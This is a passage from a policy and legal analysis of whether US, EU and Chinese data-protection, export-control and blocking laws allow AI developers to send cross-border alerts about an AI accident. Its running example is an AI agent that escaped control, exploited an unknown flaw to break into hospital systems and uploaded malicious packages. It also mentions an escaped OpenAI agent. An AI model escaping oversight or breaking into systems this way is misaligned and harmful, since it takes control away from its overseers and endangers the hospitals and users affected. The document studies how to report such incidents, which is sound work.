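The San Francisco developer has an easier time. *Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking* (Sacks, Luo and Webster, 2024) described barriers to data transfers accumulating on both sides. The main American barrier, the Justice Department's data security programme (28 CFR Part 202), took effect more than a year later, in April 2025. As issued, it names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

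The rule applies to sensitive data about Americans above certain quantities, counted over twelve months. The threshold is more than 100 people for human genomic data, 1,000 people for biometric identifiers, 1,000 devices for precise location, 10,000 people for health or financial data, and 100,000 people for combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as a name linked to a device number. Certain government-related data are covered in any quantity. The example's 2,000 users are below the thresholds for health or financial data and for ordinary identifiers, but a log with their voiceprints or location traces could exceed the thresholds for biometric identifiers or precise location.

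Even a larger log would probably fall outside the rule, which regulates commercial dealings. It prohibits or restricts the sale and licensing of data, along with vendor, employment and investment agreements that give access to the data. A firm that sends a warning free of charge has made none of these deals. *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China* reports the Justice Department's argument that the United States steps in only when a specific commercial transaction creates a security risk, while China restricts exports by default, a contrast that is mostly accurate for alerts.

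Whether the rule applies also depends on the recipient. A body with its principal office in Shanghai would be a restricted recipient, but a body in Geneva would not become one merely by employing a Chinese citizen who lives there. The rule exempts transactions that federal law or an international agreement of the United States requires or authorises. The regulation's examples include the constitution of the World Health Organization and agreements on civil aviation, but no agreement on AI incidents. The public statements about September's bilateral channel do not mention company data. A future agreement that expressly authorised firms' alerts could bring them within the exemption.

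Model weights are not themselves personal data. But one of the Justice Department's examples concerns a chatbot that can reproduce bulk personal data from its training, so a developer with such a model would have to consider the rule when licensing it to a restricted recipient.

### European transfers to an international organisation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to either developer if it offers its service to people in the EU and their data are in the log. The GDPR expressly covers transfers to international organisations, which it defines as bodies under public international law or bodies set up by agreement between two or more countries. The firm needs safeguards, such as standard contractual clauses agreed with the receiving body beforehand, unless the European Commission has declared that body's data protection adequate. The Commission made its first such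 decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, only in 2025.

Without either, the firm has to rely on the exceptions in Article 49. One permits transfers necessary for important reasons of public interest, if EU law or the relevant member state's law recognises that interest. An interest recognised only in American or Chinese law is not enough. The regulation's examples include contact tracing during a disease outbreak, and a warning that stops malicious software from spreading through hospitals is a reasonable parallel.

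The vital-interests exception allows a transfer to protect the life of the person concerned or of someone else, but only if the person whose data the firm sends is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Two thousand users do not meet that condition just because nobody has time to ask them. A last exception permits an occasional transfer about a limited number of people for compelling legitimate interests, if the firm informs the regulator. European data protection authorities interpret all these exceptions narrowly, so a lawyer in San Francisco, like one in Beijing, would tell the engineers to remove personal data from the log.

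Protective indicators raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that a dynamic IP address can be personal data if the party holding it has legal means of identifying the user. A hospital server's address is unlikely to identify anyone, but a hijacked home computer's might. The public-interest exception would probably cover the home computer's address, and network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data under the regulation.

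### What each regime would do to the four layers

In the table, "settled" means the answer follows from the text of the rule, and "reading" means it depends on how someone interprets vague wording. The table leaves out export controls, as well as Article 36 of China's Data Security Law and Article 48 of the GDPR, which cover giving data to foreign authorities.

| Layer | China | United States (Part 202) | EU (GDPR) |
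|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | No export filing if no authority has named the data as important (reading, but a strong one); not espionage (reading) | Outside the rule (settled) | Outside, except for a named contact person (settled) |
| 2. Protective indicators | Probably no filing (reading) | Outside the rule (settled) | Some addresses are personal data (settled); public-interest exception probably fits (reading) |
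| 3. Cause and logs | Flaw may be important data (reading); stripped log needs no personal-data filing (settled); sensitive user data need a contract or certification (settled) unless the emergency relief applies (reading) | Outside, because no commercial deal takes place (reading) | Anonymised log is free (settled); exceptions are doubtful for the full log (reading) |
| 4. Model detail | May be important data, or a state secret in a government project (reading) | Outside, unless the model can reproduce bulk personal data (reading) | Outside, unless someone can extract personal data from it (reading) |

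### Whether vagueness is enough to silence a firm

So many of the Chinese entries rest on interpretation that a firm might stay silent even if no one forbade it to report. There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Sacks and colleagues report that under the 2022 rules organisations sometimes held data back voluntarily in case an official deemed them important. Cory argues that the loose definition lets regulators designate commercial data as sensitive after the event. Cory also cites a September 2025 penalty against the fashion house Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval. That case shows that the regulator enforces its rules, but it is weak evidence about vagueness, because the duty to use one of the export procedures is among the clearer parts of the system.

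Some rule changes support the view that the problem is shrinking. The 2024 provisions raised the threshold for a full assessment of ordinary personal information from 100,000 people to 1 million, and shortened the period over which firms count those people. Zhang Peng, a newsletter author quoted by Sacks and colleagues, sees a new emphasis on "specificity" and "precision" in the definition of important data. Free-trade zones may publish "negative lists" of data that need a procedure, and firms in the zone can export everything else without one. By June 2025 such lists covered 17 sectors, and the regulator had confirmed that one zone's list also applies in the others. Under the 2025 classification rules, officials must keep state secrets to a minimum.

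Cory doubts that these reforms have made a significant commercial difference, partly because large companies still exceed the thresholds. The reforms help an alert more than they help a retailer's customer database. Two thousand users is a small number relative to any of the thresholds, and an alert contains almost nothing that a catalogue is likely to list. So the optimists are mostly right about the first two layers where data transfers are concerned.

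They are less convincing about espionage, where no threshold or list protects the sender. Regulators have also relaxed only some of the rules. Atlantic Council's *Balancing openess and control* (2026) found that recent drafts on health and genetic data ease lower-risk collaboration but keep tight control of strategically sensitive data, and that uncertainty remains a defining feature of the system. The lawyers Zhou and Li (2026), in *Recent Developments in China's AI Data Security Rules*, say that Chinese authorities regard AI technology, data and talent connected with China as strategic assets. An alert's description of the flaw and details of the model are closer to that category than any customer list is.

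The word "alone" is also too strong. An eleven-week assessment would stop an urgent message even if every firm knew exactly which data required it. The evidence of firms holding back comes from ordinary commerce, where a company that delays a transfer usually loses money and so has a reason to test the limits of the law. A developer that withholds an alert loses nothing that day, while the person who sends it may face a fine or detention. Vague law therefore probably deters alerts more than trade, and fewer restrictions on customer data would do little to change that.

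## Does an alert count as controlled technology? American and Chinese export controls

Data law lets the San Francisco developer send almost all of its alert, and the Beijing developer's remaining doubts are mostly about the unpatched flaw and the model. Export controls deal with that kind of material. They restrict know-how, and in the United States they apply even if the sender shares the information for free.

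### How American law defines technology and export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most goods, software and technology that are not weapons. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, or for tasks such as installing and repairing it. The information can take any form, so both a blueprint and a telephone call can contain technology.

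Much of the alert falls outside the definition because it is not "necessary" for building or running anything. This includes the time of the escape, the addresses of captured servers, and a signature that lets a scanner recognise a malicious program without showing anyone how to write one. A good description of the flaw comes much closer to the definition, because an attacker could build a break-in tool from it. The model's architecture and weights also come much closer. Test results are in between, since a score shows what the agent can do, while a full test report may show how to make another agent do it.

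An export is any transmission out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Green card holders do not count as foreign persons. If one of the engineers who shut the agent down at 09:40 is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, discussing a controlled detail of the model with that engineer could require the same licence as e-mailing it to Shanghai. A similar rule on re-exports could apply if a Chinese duty officer reads the message at a receiving body in Geneva.

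Most technology needs no licence for most destinations. The regulations list sensitive items by number and put everything else in a class called EAR99, which firms may send without a licence almost anywhere except to embargoed countries, certain blacklisted organisations and some military or weapons users. If a firm needs a licence, the government has up to 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the president. An applicant can ask for emergency processing but is not guaranteed an answer within hours. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

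The regulations do not cover published information. Unclassified technology counts as published once the public can obtain it, for instance from an open website, and share it without restriction. Controlling facts that anyone can read would achieve little, and in the United States it would also raise free-speech objections.

### The 2025 control on model weights

For a few months in 2025, the US control list had an entry, 4E091, for the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The Biden administration created it that January in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Exporting the weights would have required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for companies based in close allies. Yuyuantantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026) cites the framework as an example of Washington sorting countries by sensitivity.

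Firms were to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told enforcement officials to ignore it. But the department had apparently still not published the formal repeal in late 2025, and officials can still enforce the entry until they remove it. A careful lawyer would therefore ask the department before a firm sends the weights of a very large closed model anywhere.

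This matters little for an alert that contains no weights, because the entry did not cover descriptions of how a model behaves. It also exempted weights that a developer had published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

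### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A year later the department restricted two models without relying on any such public entry. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the June 12 order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos used export controls. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the result was a licensing system in practice.

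The most likely mechanism is an "is informed" letter. The department can use one to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular items, users or destinations, without first changing the public rules. It used such letters in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China. A letter can take effect the day it arrives, which would fit the speed of the Anthropic order.

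The order concerned access to the models, which was already a broad use of export law, since the department's older guidance suggested that a foreign customer who only uses software over the internet has not received an export. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone, which could explain why Anthropic withdrew Fable from Americans too.

If either model had escaped on June 20, a restriction on access would not have stopped Anthropic from telling a foreign body about it, because the notice and the protective indicators do not let anyone use a model. But foreign evaluators who wanted to rerun the escape through a remote connection would have needed the access that the order restricted. A differently worded letter could cover technical information about a model, including detailed test results. A firm whose lawyers had cleared a standard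 alert form in May would have had to check it again in June.

### Technical data under the arms rules

The State Department administers separate rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. They restrict "technical data", meaning information required to design, produce, operate, repair, test or modify an item on the official munitions list. They exempt general scientific principles and basic descriptions of what a system does.

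Breaking into a hospital does not legally make a commercial agent a weapon. A version that the developer had adapted for military hacking might well be one, and its logs and test results could then be technical data. The arms rules restrict who can read such data more tightly than the commercial rules do. Releasing it to a foreign national counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has held citizenship. The State Department normally refuses licences for China, and a firm that learns of a transfer to China must report it immediately.

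A developer with military customers should therefore work out beforehand which of its systems fall under these rules. If its commercial agent escapes, the alert should not mention the military version.

### Passing an alert to firms on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. An American firm needs a licence to send most of them anything that is subject to the commercial regulations, including EAR99 information that it could send without a licence to an unlisted company in the same country. Huawei joined the list in 2019. Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, followed in January 2025.

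Defenders reportedly used Z.ai's model to contain OpenAI's escaped agent, which they could do because Z.ai had published the model. OpenAI would probably have needed a licence to send Z.ai an unpublished technical account of the escape.

A receiving body makes this problem worse because its purpose is to pass alerts on. If the San Francisco developer sends technology to Geneva knowing that it will go to Huawei, American law treats this as an export to Huawei, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The developer would have that knowledge if the body promised every participant the same information. It could still send the notice and most of the indicators, because they are not technology. It may not be able to send the description of the flaw, although Huawei runs a large cloud business and would need it as much as anyone.

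The department has dealt with a similar problem before. After it listed Huawei, it issued a temporary licence that let firms tell Huawei about security flaws in equipment Huawei owned or controlled. In August 2020 it replaced this with a narrower, permanent permission for research critical to keeping existing networks running. That might cover a warning about a vulnerable server program on Huawei's machines, but it doesn't apply to any other listed firm.

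Extending it would be a political decision, and relations between the two countries are poor. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke such measures. In the same statement, the ministry said it hoped the two governments would make good use of their AI dialogue, where an exemption for warnings would be a fairly modest request.

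### Two American exemptions that could serve as models

American export controls on hacking tools exempt something very close to an alert. About 40 states coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which restricts technology for developing "intrusion software", programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or run an outsider's instructions. Security researchers protested that this would restrict people who report flaws to get them fixed. In 2017 the group agreed to exempt "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", and the United States adopted the exemptions in a rule of October 2021.

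Both definitions depend on the recipient's job and the sender's purpose. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for "conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with people who have the same responsibility. Neither definition depends on nationality. The maker of the server program qualifies, and so do the national emergency teams in Germany and Brazil. A receiving body would qualify if its mandate included coordinating repairs, but probably not if it only collected statistics.

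The exemption removes information from the intrusion-software entries, but that information is usually still EAR99 technology, so a firm on the Entity List cannot receive it without a licence. The exemption also covers only cybersecurity, so an alert about an AI system that was helping someone to make a pathogen would need another legal basis.

The exemption for technical standards applies even to organisations on the Entity List. After Huawei was listed, some American engineers held back in international standards meetings because they could not tell whether they needed a licence to make a technical remark in front of a Huawei employee. In June 2020, thirteen months after the listing, the Commerce Department allowed such exchanges with Huawei without a licence. It extended the permission to other listed organisations in September 2022 and revised it again in July 2024. Participants may share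 certain technology, but only to develop a standard that they intend to publish.

This episode is also better evidence than anything from the Chinese data rules that vague law silences people. Nobody had forbidden the engineers to speak, and they had commercial reasons to take part. The government eventually judged the problem serious enough to change the rule.

A future exemption for alerts could combine the purpose test from the hacking rules with the standards exemption's coverage of listed firms. However, the reasoning behind the standards exemption applies only partly to alerts. The technology shared in standards work helps to produce a public document, so letting a listed company see it early does little harm. Protective indicators are similar, since defenders everywhere should have them. But a description of an unpatched flaw has to stay confidential until the flaw is fixed, and American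 officials would have to trust a company they regard as a security risk to keep it so.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own controls in *Announcement No. 48* (2026), issued by the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The announcement contains a draft that is not yet binding and a duty that took effect that day. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the catalogue of technologies that firms may not export or may export only under licence. The public could comment until November 15. The ministries had published no final catalogue by October 28, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026).

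Firms must already register on the commerce ministry's website before they export any technology in the draft catalogue, and this duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The details they must enter include who is sending and receiving the technology, its destination and use, and the expected price. Under the announcement, the duty applies to transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and a change that puts its owner under foreign control. The ministry can add other triggers by notice.

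An alert matches none of these. The Beijing developer does not sell or license anything to the receiving body, and a warning has no expected price. The developer could therefore send its alert today without registering, unless the ministry tells it otherwise. The commerce ministry has told reporters, in published answers, that firms must judge for themselves whether a technology falls within the duty, but may consult the two ministries if they have difficulty.

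If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, these AI items would matter most to an alert. The thresholds come from Token Runner's reading of the annex and from Rong (2026), *No Escape Now: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The largest models | Restricted | Any one of: at least 10^26 training operations; at least 2 trillion parameters; a global top-ten place on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export |
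| Models that firms train on protected data and then offer as a service | Prohibited for core data, restricted for important data | The class of the data; size is irrelevant |
| Advanced agents | Restricted; prohibited if mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | For example, plans of at least 20 steps, 60 agents working together, or 200 outside tools, each with minimum success rates |
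| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | The purpose of the technology |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Restricted | The purpose of the technology |

The computing threshold is the one the United States announced and then abandoned. The ranking test is harder to apply in an emergency, because a model's rank can change between the day a lawyer classifies it and the day it escapes. According to Rong, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but it would qualify through its ranking if DeepSeek had not already published its weights.

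Given the second row, uncertainty about what counts as important data matters more, because a developer that does not know whether its training data include any also cannot know whether its model needs an export licence.

Licensing under the existing Chinese system is slow. Officials have up to 30 working days to decide whether a firm may negotiate the export, then up to 15 more to review the contract. The whole process can take nine weeks, barely less than the data-export assessment.

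### Malicious code, vulnerabilities and public technology

The two hacking items are a concern for this alert because the agent broke in through an unknown flaw and uploaded malicious packages. But in its explanation of the draft, the ministry says it wants to keep these techniques from people who could attack critical infrastructure or government systems, and that the controls do not cover products made with a listed technology. On that reasoning, the malicious packages are products of the agent. Their names and signatures do not reveal how it generates or mutates code, so the indicators should be free to leave the country.

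The activity log is less safe to share. It records, step by step, how the agent looked for the flaw and wrote the packages, so a skilled reader could perhaps learn the method. The firm could remove the agent's reasoning and keep only a timeline of its actions. Investigators would lose some of what they want, but the timeline would still show them which systems to check.

The description of the flaw faces a more immediate obstacle in China's 2021 rules on security vulnerabilities in network products. These forbid anyone who finds a flaw from sharing it with foreign organisations or individuals before it is disclosed, except with the product's provider. The Beijing developer may therefore tell the maker of the server program, even if the maker is in California, but probably not a receiving body. American law has a broader exemption, which also covers anyone who coordinates the repair.

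Much ordinary business would stay outside the new controls. Companies could still offer restricted models to foreign customers through apps, websites and programming interfaces (APIs), because the technology itself stays in China, but installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export. This suggests that the Beijing developer could handle layer 4 by letting foreign evaluators question its model through an API without sending them its weights. The Chinese approach is nearly the reverse of the June order in the United States, which restricted access.

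Technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, is also exempt. New open releases are not exempt, but Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar Power* (2026) reports that they would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says officials would issue more or less on application.

It is unclear whether a warning counts as a technology export. China's regulations define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and an unpaid emergency message is hardly trade. But the commerce ministry says in its answers that the core question is whether restricted technology moves from China to a place abroad. An official who applied that test literally could treat detailed logs as an export, whatever the firm's reason for sending them. A standing channel with forms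 and regular contacts also looks more like technical cooperation than a single telephone call does.

Under the draft's section on biomedicine, restricted technologies would qualify for automatic licences when a public health emergency or humanitarian rescue calls for them. The AI section has no equivalent. It would ease exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for building capacity, sharing technology and writing rules, but it does not mention accidents. The ministry gives loss of control over AI as one of its reasons for the controls, so it could reasonably copy the biomedical clause into the AI section.

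### The first registrations

Yuyuantantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered by October 22. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. The company's registration covers the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Cailian Press' *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration for Taking AI Models Overseas* (2026).

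AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval. The announcement only requires firms to register, and as Token Runner points out, registration is not a licence. Both companies finished within six days of the announcement, which is much faster than any licensing procedure. A six-day delay would be tolerable for sharing details of a model but too long for sharing server addresses. Both companies stood to benefit from registering quickly, and the officials wanted to show that the new system worked, so neither case shows how the ministry would treat a firm that reported an embarrassing accident.

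The founder of a start-up told Cailian Press that smaller developers previously had to guess where the limits were and held back abroad to avoid the risk. Clear thresholds would help them. Two lawyers who took part in consultations on the draft told Yuyuantantian that companies now mainly want more precise operating instructions. A sentence on emergency warnings would fit easily into those instructions.

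### What both systems would do to the four layers

The table assumes that the model is commercial and that China's ministries adopt the draft unchanged. Until they do, China's restrictions on models and agents impose only a duty to register, which an alert does not trigger.

| Layer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Not technology, so it can go to anyone | No item covers it |
| 2. Protective indicators | Mostly not technology; publication removes the remaining doubt about listed firms | Probably products of the agent, which are outside the controls |
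| 3. Cause and logs | The flaw may go to those who repair it or coordinate repairs, but a listed firm needs a licence; the log depends on how much method it reveals | The flaw may go to the program's maker but probably not to a receiving body; a full log may need a licence, and a bare timeline should not |
| 4. Model detail | Summaries of tests are usually free; detailed designs need a licence for listed firms; weights of the largest closed models need clearance first | Weights and designs of restricted models need a licence; questions through an API do not |

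Export controls therefore support the view that firms can report directly if the message is narrow. In both countries, the controls barely restrict the two most urgent layers, and problems begin with the explanation of how the accident happened. Someone who thinks only governments should report could fairly answer that the June order came without warning, and that a ministry that can add registration triggers by notice could also move quickly.

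### Whether publishing the alert avoids the controls

If published information is exempt from export controls, the simplest solution would be to put the whole alert on a website. The San Francisco developer can generally post unclassified commercial technology without a licence, and once it is public, Huawei and Z.ai can read it. The receiving body could also pass it on without checking anyone's nationality. The arms rules are an exception, because the State Department's position is that a firm needs government approval before it makes technical data public.

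The Beijing developer would gain less from publishing. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so publishing something for the first time could itself be an export that needs an automatic licence. This doesn't affect the notice or the indicators, which need no licence anyway. Publishing the flaw is more difficult, because the 2021 rules generally forbid publishing a vulnerability before the maker has a fix ready.

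That prohibition reflects ordinary security practice. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days before they publish. If either developer posted the description at 10:00 on the Tuesday, defenders would have no patch to install, while criminals could attack every server that ran the program. Publication could expose machines in every country, not just the two where the agent had captured them. Some defenders could disconnect their servers or block the vulnerable function, but a hospital cannot always do that during working hours.

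Publishing even the list of captured servers is risky. Other attackers could use it to find machines that run the vulnerable program, and it would identify the hospital group as a victim before the group has had time to respond. Publishing the names of the malicious packages and the signatures is much less risky and helps anyone who might have downloaded the packages.

A firm could therefore publish the notice, the package names and the signatures, and send the server addresses privately to the hosting companies and national emergency teams. It would disclose the flaw only to the program's maker. Both developers could probably do this on the first morning without an export licence. The receiving body would learn of the flaw later, from the maker, unless the alert came from San Francisco and the body helped coordinate the repair.

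## Is an international body a foreign authority? Blocking statutes

An alert that contains no restricted data or technology may still break a blocking statute, depending on who receives it. Several states adopted such laws in the decades after the Second World War because American courts and regulators kept demanding documents from companies in other countries. France, for example, passed its law in 1968 after American maritime regulators asked French shipping lines for their records. American sanctions later prompted more blocking statutes.

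Some blocking statutes forbid firms to hand over information, usually evidence. Others forbid them to obey a foreign measure, such as a ban on trade with Iran, and restrict information only when the measure requires firms to provide it. The first kind is the greater risk for a firm sending an alert, because nobody has ordered the firm to send it.

### Article 36 of China's Data Security Law

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in mainland China to the "justice or law enforcement institutions of foreign countries" without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. A firm that breaks this rule risks a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the firm can lose its licence. The people responsible can be fined up to 500,000 yuan.

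The ban depends on where the data are stored, not where they came from, according to *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* (Zhou, Li and Chen, 2021). If the Beijing developer had run its test on servers in Singapore and kept the activity log there, Article 36 would not cover the log.

The law covers only recorded information. CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Jingtian & Gongcheng, does not count spoken testimony as data until someone documents it. On that view, an engineer who phones the notice in to the receiving body has provided no data. That argument might protect a two-minute warning, but it would sound like an excuse if the engineer read the log aloud.

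### Whether the ban covers a United Nations agency or a joint office

No Chinese court or ministry appears to have published a ruling or guidance on whether an international organisation counts as a foreign judicial or law enforcement body under Article 36. The wording favours a firm that wants to report, because a United Nations agency doesn't belong to a foreign country, China is a UN member, and an office that receives warnings doesn't try cases or enforce laws.

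China's 2018 law on international criminal judicial assistance supports this reading. The law, which the law firm Willkie (2018) calls a "blocking statute" for criminal investigations, forbids anyone in China to give evidence to "foreign countries" without consent. Its closing provisions apply the same procedures by analogy to assistance between China and international organisations. Legislators had therefore already included such organisations in one law, but they did not do so in Article 36. This argument rests on one missing phrase, however, and an official could answer that nobody was thinking about international organisations in 2021.

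The best counter-argument comes from China's dealings with the European Union. In 2026 the Justice Ministry twice condemned EU investigations under a decree against foreign states' measures. The EU has 27 member states, so having many members evidently does not exempt a body. However, the decree is separate from Article 36, and the EU can inspect offices and fine companies, which a receiving body could not do. Those powers probably matter most. Zhou and colleagues read "law enforcement" broadly enough to include any executive branch of the American government, with the Securities and Exchange Commission as an example, so a body that could investigate or punish firms would be at risk whatever its name.

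The closest existing case is the World Bank, which investigates fraud in the projects it funds and can bar companies from future contracts. Kobre & Kim's *Wade Weems Analyzes World Bank Investigations from a Chinese Perspective* (2020) warned that China's secrecy and data privacy laws could complicate those investigations for Chinese contractors. The warning predates Article 36 and concerns a body that can punish the firms it questions.

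A joint office of the American and Chinese governments is a harder case. If its American staff were on loan from the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, a Chinese investigator could say that the developer had handed data to a foreign law-enforcement agency. The developer would reply that Chinese officials worked in the same office and had received the same message. That is a good reply, but Article 36 requires approval, and the presence of Chinese officials does not amount to approval. The agreement setting up the office could solve this by stating that Chinese firms have approval to send it alerts.

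### Information that nobody requested

Article 36 also applies when a firm volunteers data. Zhou and colleagues compared the drafts of the law and found that the first two covered only data that a foreign authority had requested, a condition the final version dropped. They conclude that a company needs approval even to volunteer information to American investigators or to file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the Beijing developer e-mailed its log to the German police at 10:00 without approval, it would therefore break the law, whatever its motives.

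Official practice seems to have become more lenient for some kinds of evidence. According to CTILS, a Chinese party that wanted to give evidence to a foreign civil court before 2023 had to apply to the Justice Ministry, which reviewed the file with the Supreme People's Court and the cyberspace regulator. In 2024 the ministry's office stopped reviewing evidence for arbitration. It later told one law firm that it no longer handled evidence for civil courts, and that the ordinary data-transfer rules applied unless the evidence involved state secrets. This is a much narrower use of Article 36 than Jones Day thought possible in *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), which suggested that the ban might reach private parties gathering evidence for a lawsuit. If a foreign court can now receive documents in a contract dispute without special approval, it would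 be odd to require approval for a warning to a body that is not a court. But the change rests on what officials told that one firm, and its lawyers say that practice could change again.

Criminal evidence is still under strict control. A firm that wants to volunteer it must apply to a review office under the Justice Ministry, which has 60 days to decide and can take longer in complex cases. The application must describe the evidence, its purpose and how the recipient will protect it, and must include the opinion of any regulator that oversees the firm. Seven bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, issued the implementing rules in April 2024, according to Liao.

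An AI accident could easily come under this procedure. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime in Germany, even if prosecutors would struggle to find anyone who intended it. The third layer of the example alert explains exactly how the agent broke in, so it is harder to defend than the notice and the protective indicators, which are meant to stop the damage. CTILS advises against disguising criminal evidence as an ordinary data transfer, for instance by sending it through a foreign lawyer or affiliate. If the receiving body let prosecutors collect evidence through it, companies that report to it would risk being suspected of the same thing.

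The purpose also matters when the duty officer calls back. The *China* page of the HCCH, the organisation behind the main treaty on taking evidence abroad, states that no foreign authority or individual may take evidence in China without permission. According to Mondaq's summary of a June 2022 question-and-answer document, the Justice Ministry applied this rule to telephone calls and video meetings with witnesses in civil cases. A duty officer who asks an engineer in Beijing which addresses to block is not taking evidence, but asking which manager approved the test may count as doing so, particularly if the hospital is preparing to sue.

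### When the receiving body passes the alert on

Even if the receiving body does not count as a foreign authority, many of the organisations it serves do. Zhou and colleagues considered a Chinese subsidiary that sends data to its foreign parent, which later gives the data to a foreign regulator. In their view, the second transfer still needs Chinese approval, even though the data have already left China. The Chinese company's liability depends on its involvement, including whether it controlled the data and whether it knew of or agreed to the disclosure.

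A receiving body would be in the same position as the foreign parent, except that it belongs to nobody. The Beijing developer would find it hard to deny knowing that its alerts would be passed on, because that is the channel's purpose. The consequences could differ between the German and Brazilian victims. Germany's emergency team is part of the federal information security office, which supervises companies and can fine them, so a Chinese official might well call it a law-enforcement institution. Brazil's national team belongs to a non-profit organisation that manages the country's internet domain names. The developer could probably send the Brazilian team a list of captured servers without worrying about Article 36, but would need to consider the article more carefully before sending the same list to the German team.

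The channel's rules on onward sharing could remove much of this risk. They could let the body give indicators to anyone who defends a network, but forbid it from giving an alert to police, courts or regulators for use against the sender unless the sender agrees. The body might also forward the server addresses without naming the firm. Leaving out the name would work well for the indicators, but badly for the notice because its main value is that a known developer vouches for it.

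Regulators would dislike such rules, and courts could ignore them. If the office were an ordinary non-profit in New York, a hospital's lawyers could subpoena its files. Treaties make a United Nations agency's archives inviolable, and a joint office would need similar immunity in its founding agreement. Without it, the Beijing developer could not honestly tell its government that the alert would stay out of an American court.

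### The 2021 blocking rules and the decrees of April 2026

China's laws against obeying foreign measures are newer and have grown quickly. In January 2021 the Commerce Ministry issued rules that let it forbid compliance with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict Chinese companies' business with third countries. It issued its first order under them on May 2, 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the order forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners for allegedly trading in Iranian oil.

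The order has no direct effect on an alert, since warning a hospital doesn't enforce anyone's sanctions. The ministry said the order does not affect China's fulfilment of its international obligations, and the 2021 rules exempt cases covered by treaties that China has joined. If China agreed by treaty that its firms may report AI emergencies, the same approach would protect their reports.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued two broader decrees in April 2026. Decree 834, issued on April 7, concerns supply-chain security. *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (Debevoise, 2026) explains that the decree repeats existing bans on unlawful "information collection activities" involving supply chains but doesn't define the term. Debevoise expects the term to cover unapproved audits, such as those that check for forced labour under American law, but not ordinary business enquiries.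 Faegre Drinker (2026) advises foreign companies to check Chinese law before they collect any supply-chain data, directly or through a contractor.

The third layer of an alert could contain some of this information, because investigators who want to know how the agent escaped may ask which company hosts the developer's test machines, where the developer buys its chips and who supplies its monitoring software. A receiving body that sent every Chinese sender a questionnaire about suppliers would be collecting supply-chain information. It would be safer to ask only for the name and version of the faulty program, which is all that other users need to protect themselves.

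Decree 835, of April 13, targets what it calls unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. The Justice Ministry leads the review of whether a foreign measure fits that description. It considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests, and it may also weigh "other factors". Once the ministry announces that a measure fits, no organisation or individual may carry it out or help to do so. Han Kun (2026) notes that officials can then inspect the premises of anyone they suspect of helping, and copy documents.

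The decree also created a Malicious Entity List for foreign organisations and individuals that promote or take part in such measures. The government can forbid anyone in China to give data to a listed organisation. A receiving body that helped a foreign regulator enforce a demand that China had condemned could in theory be listed, which would prevent Chinese firms from sending it any reports. Chinese companies may apply to the ministry for a waiver in special circumstances, but nobody outside the government knows how long a decision takes.

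### The finding on the EU's inquiry into JD.com

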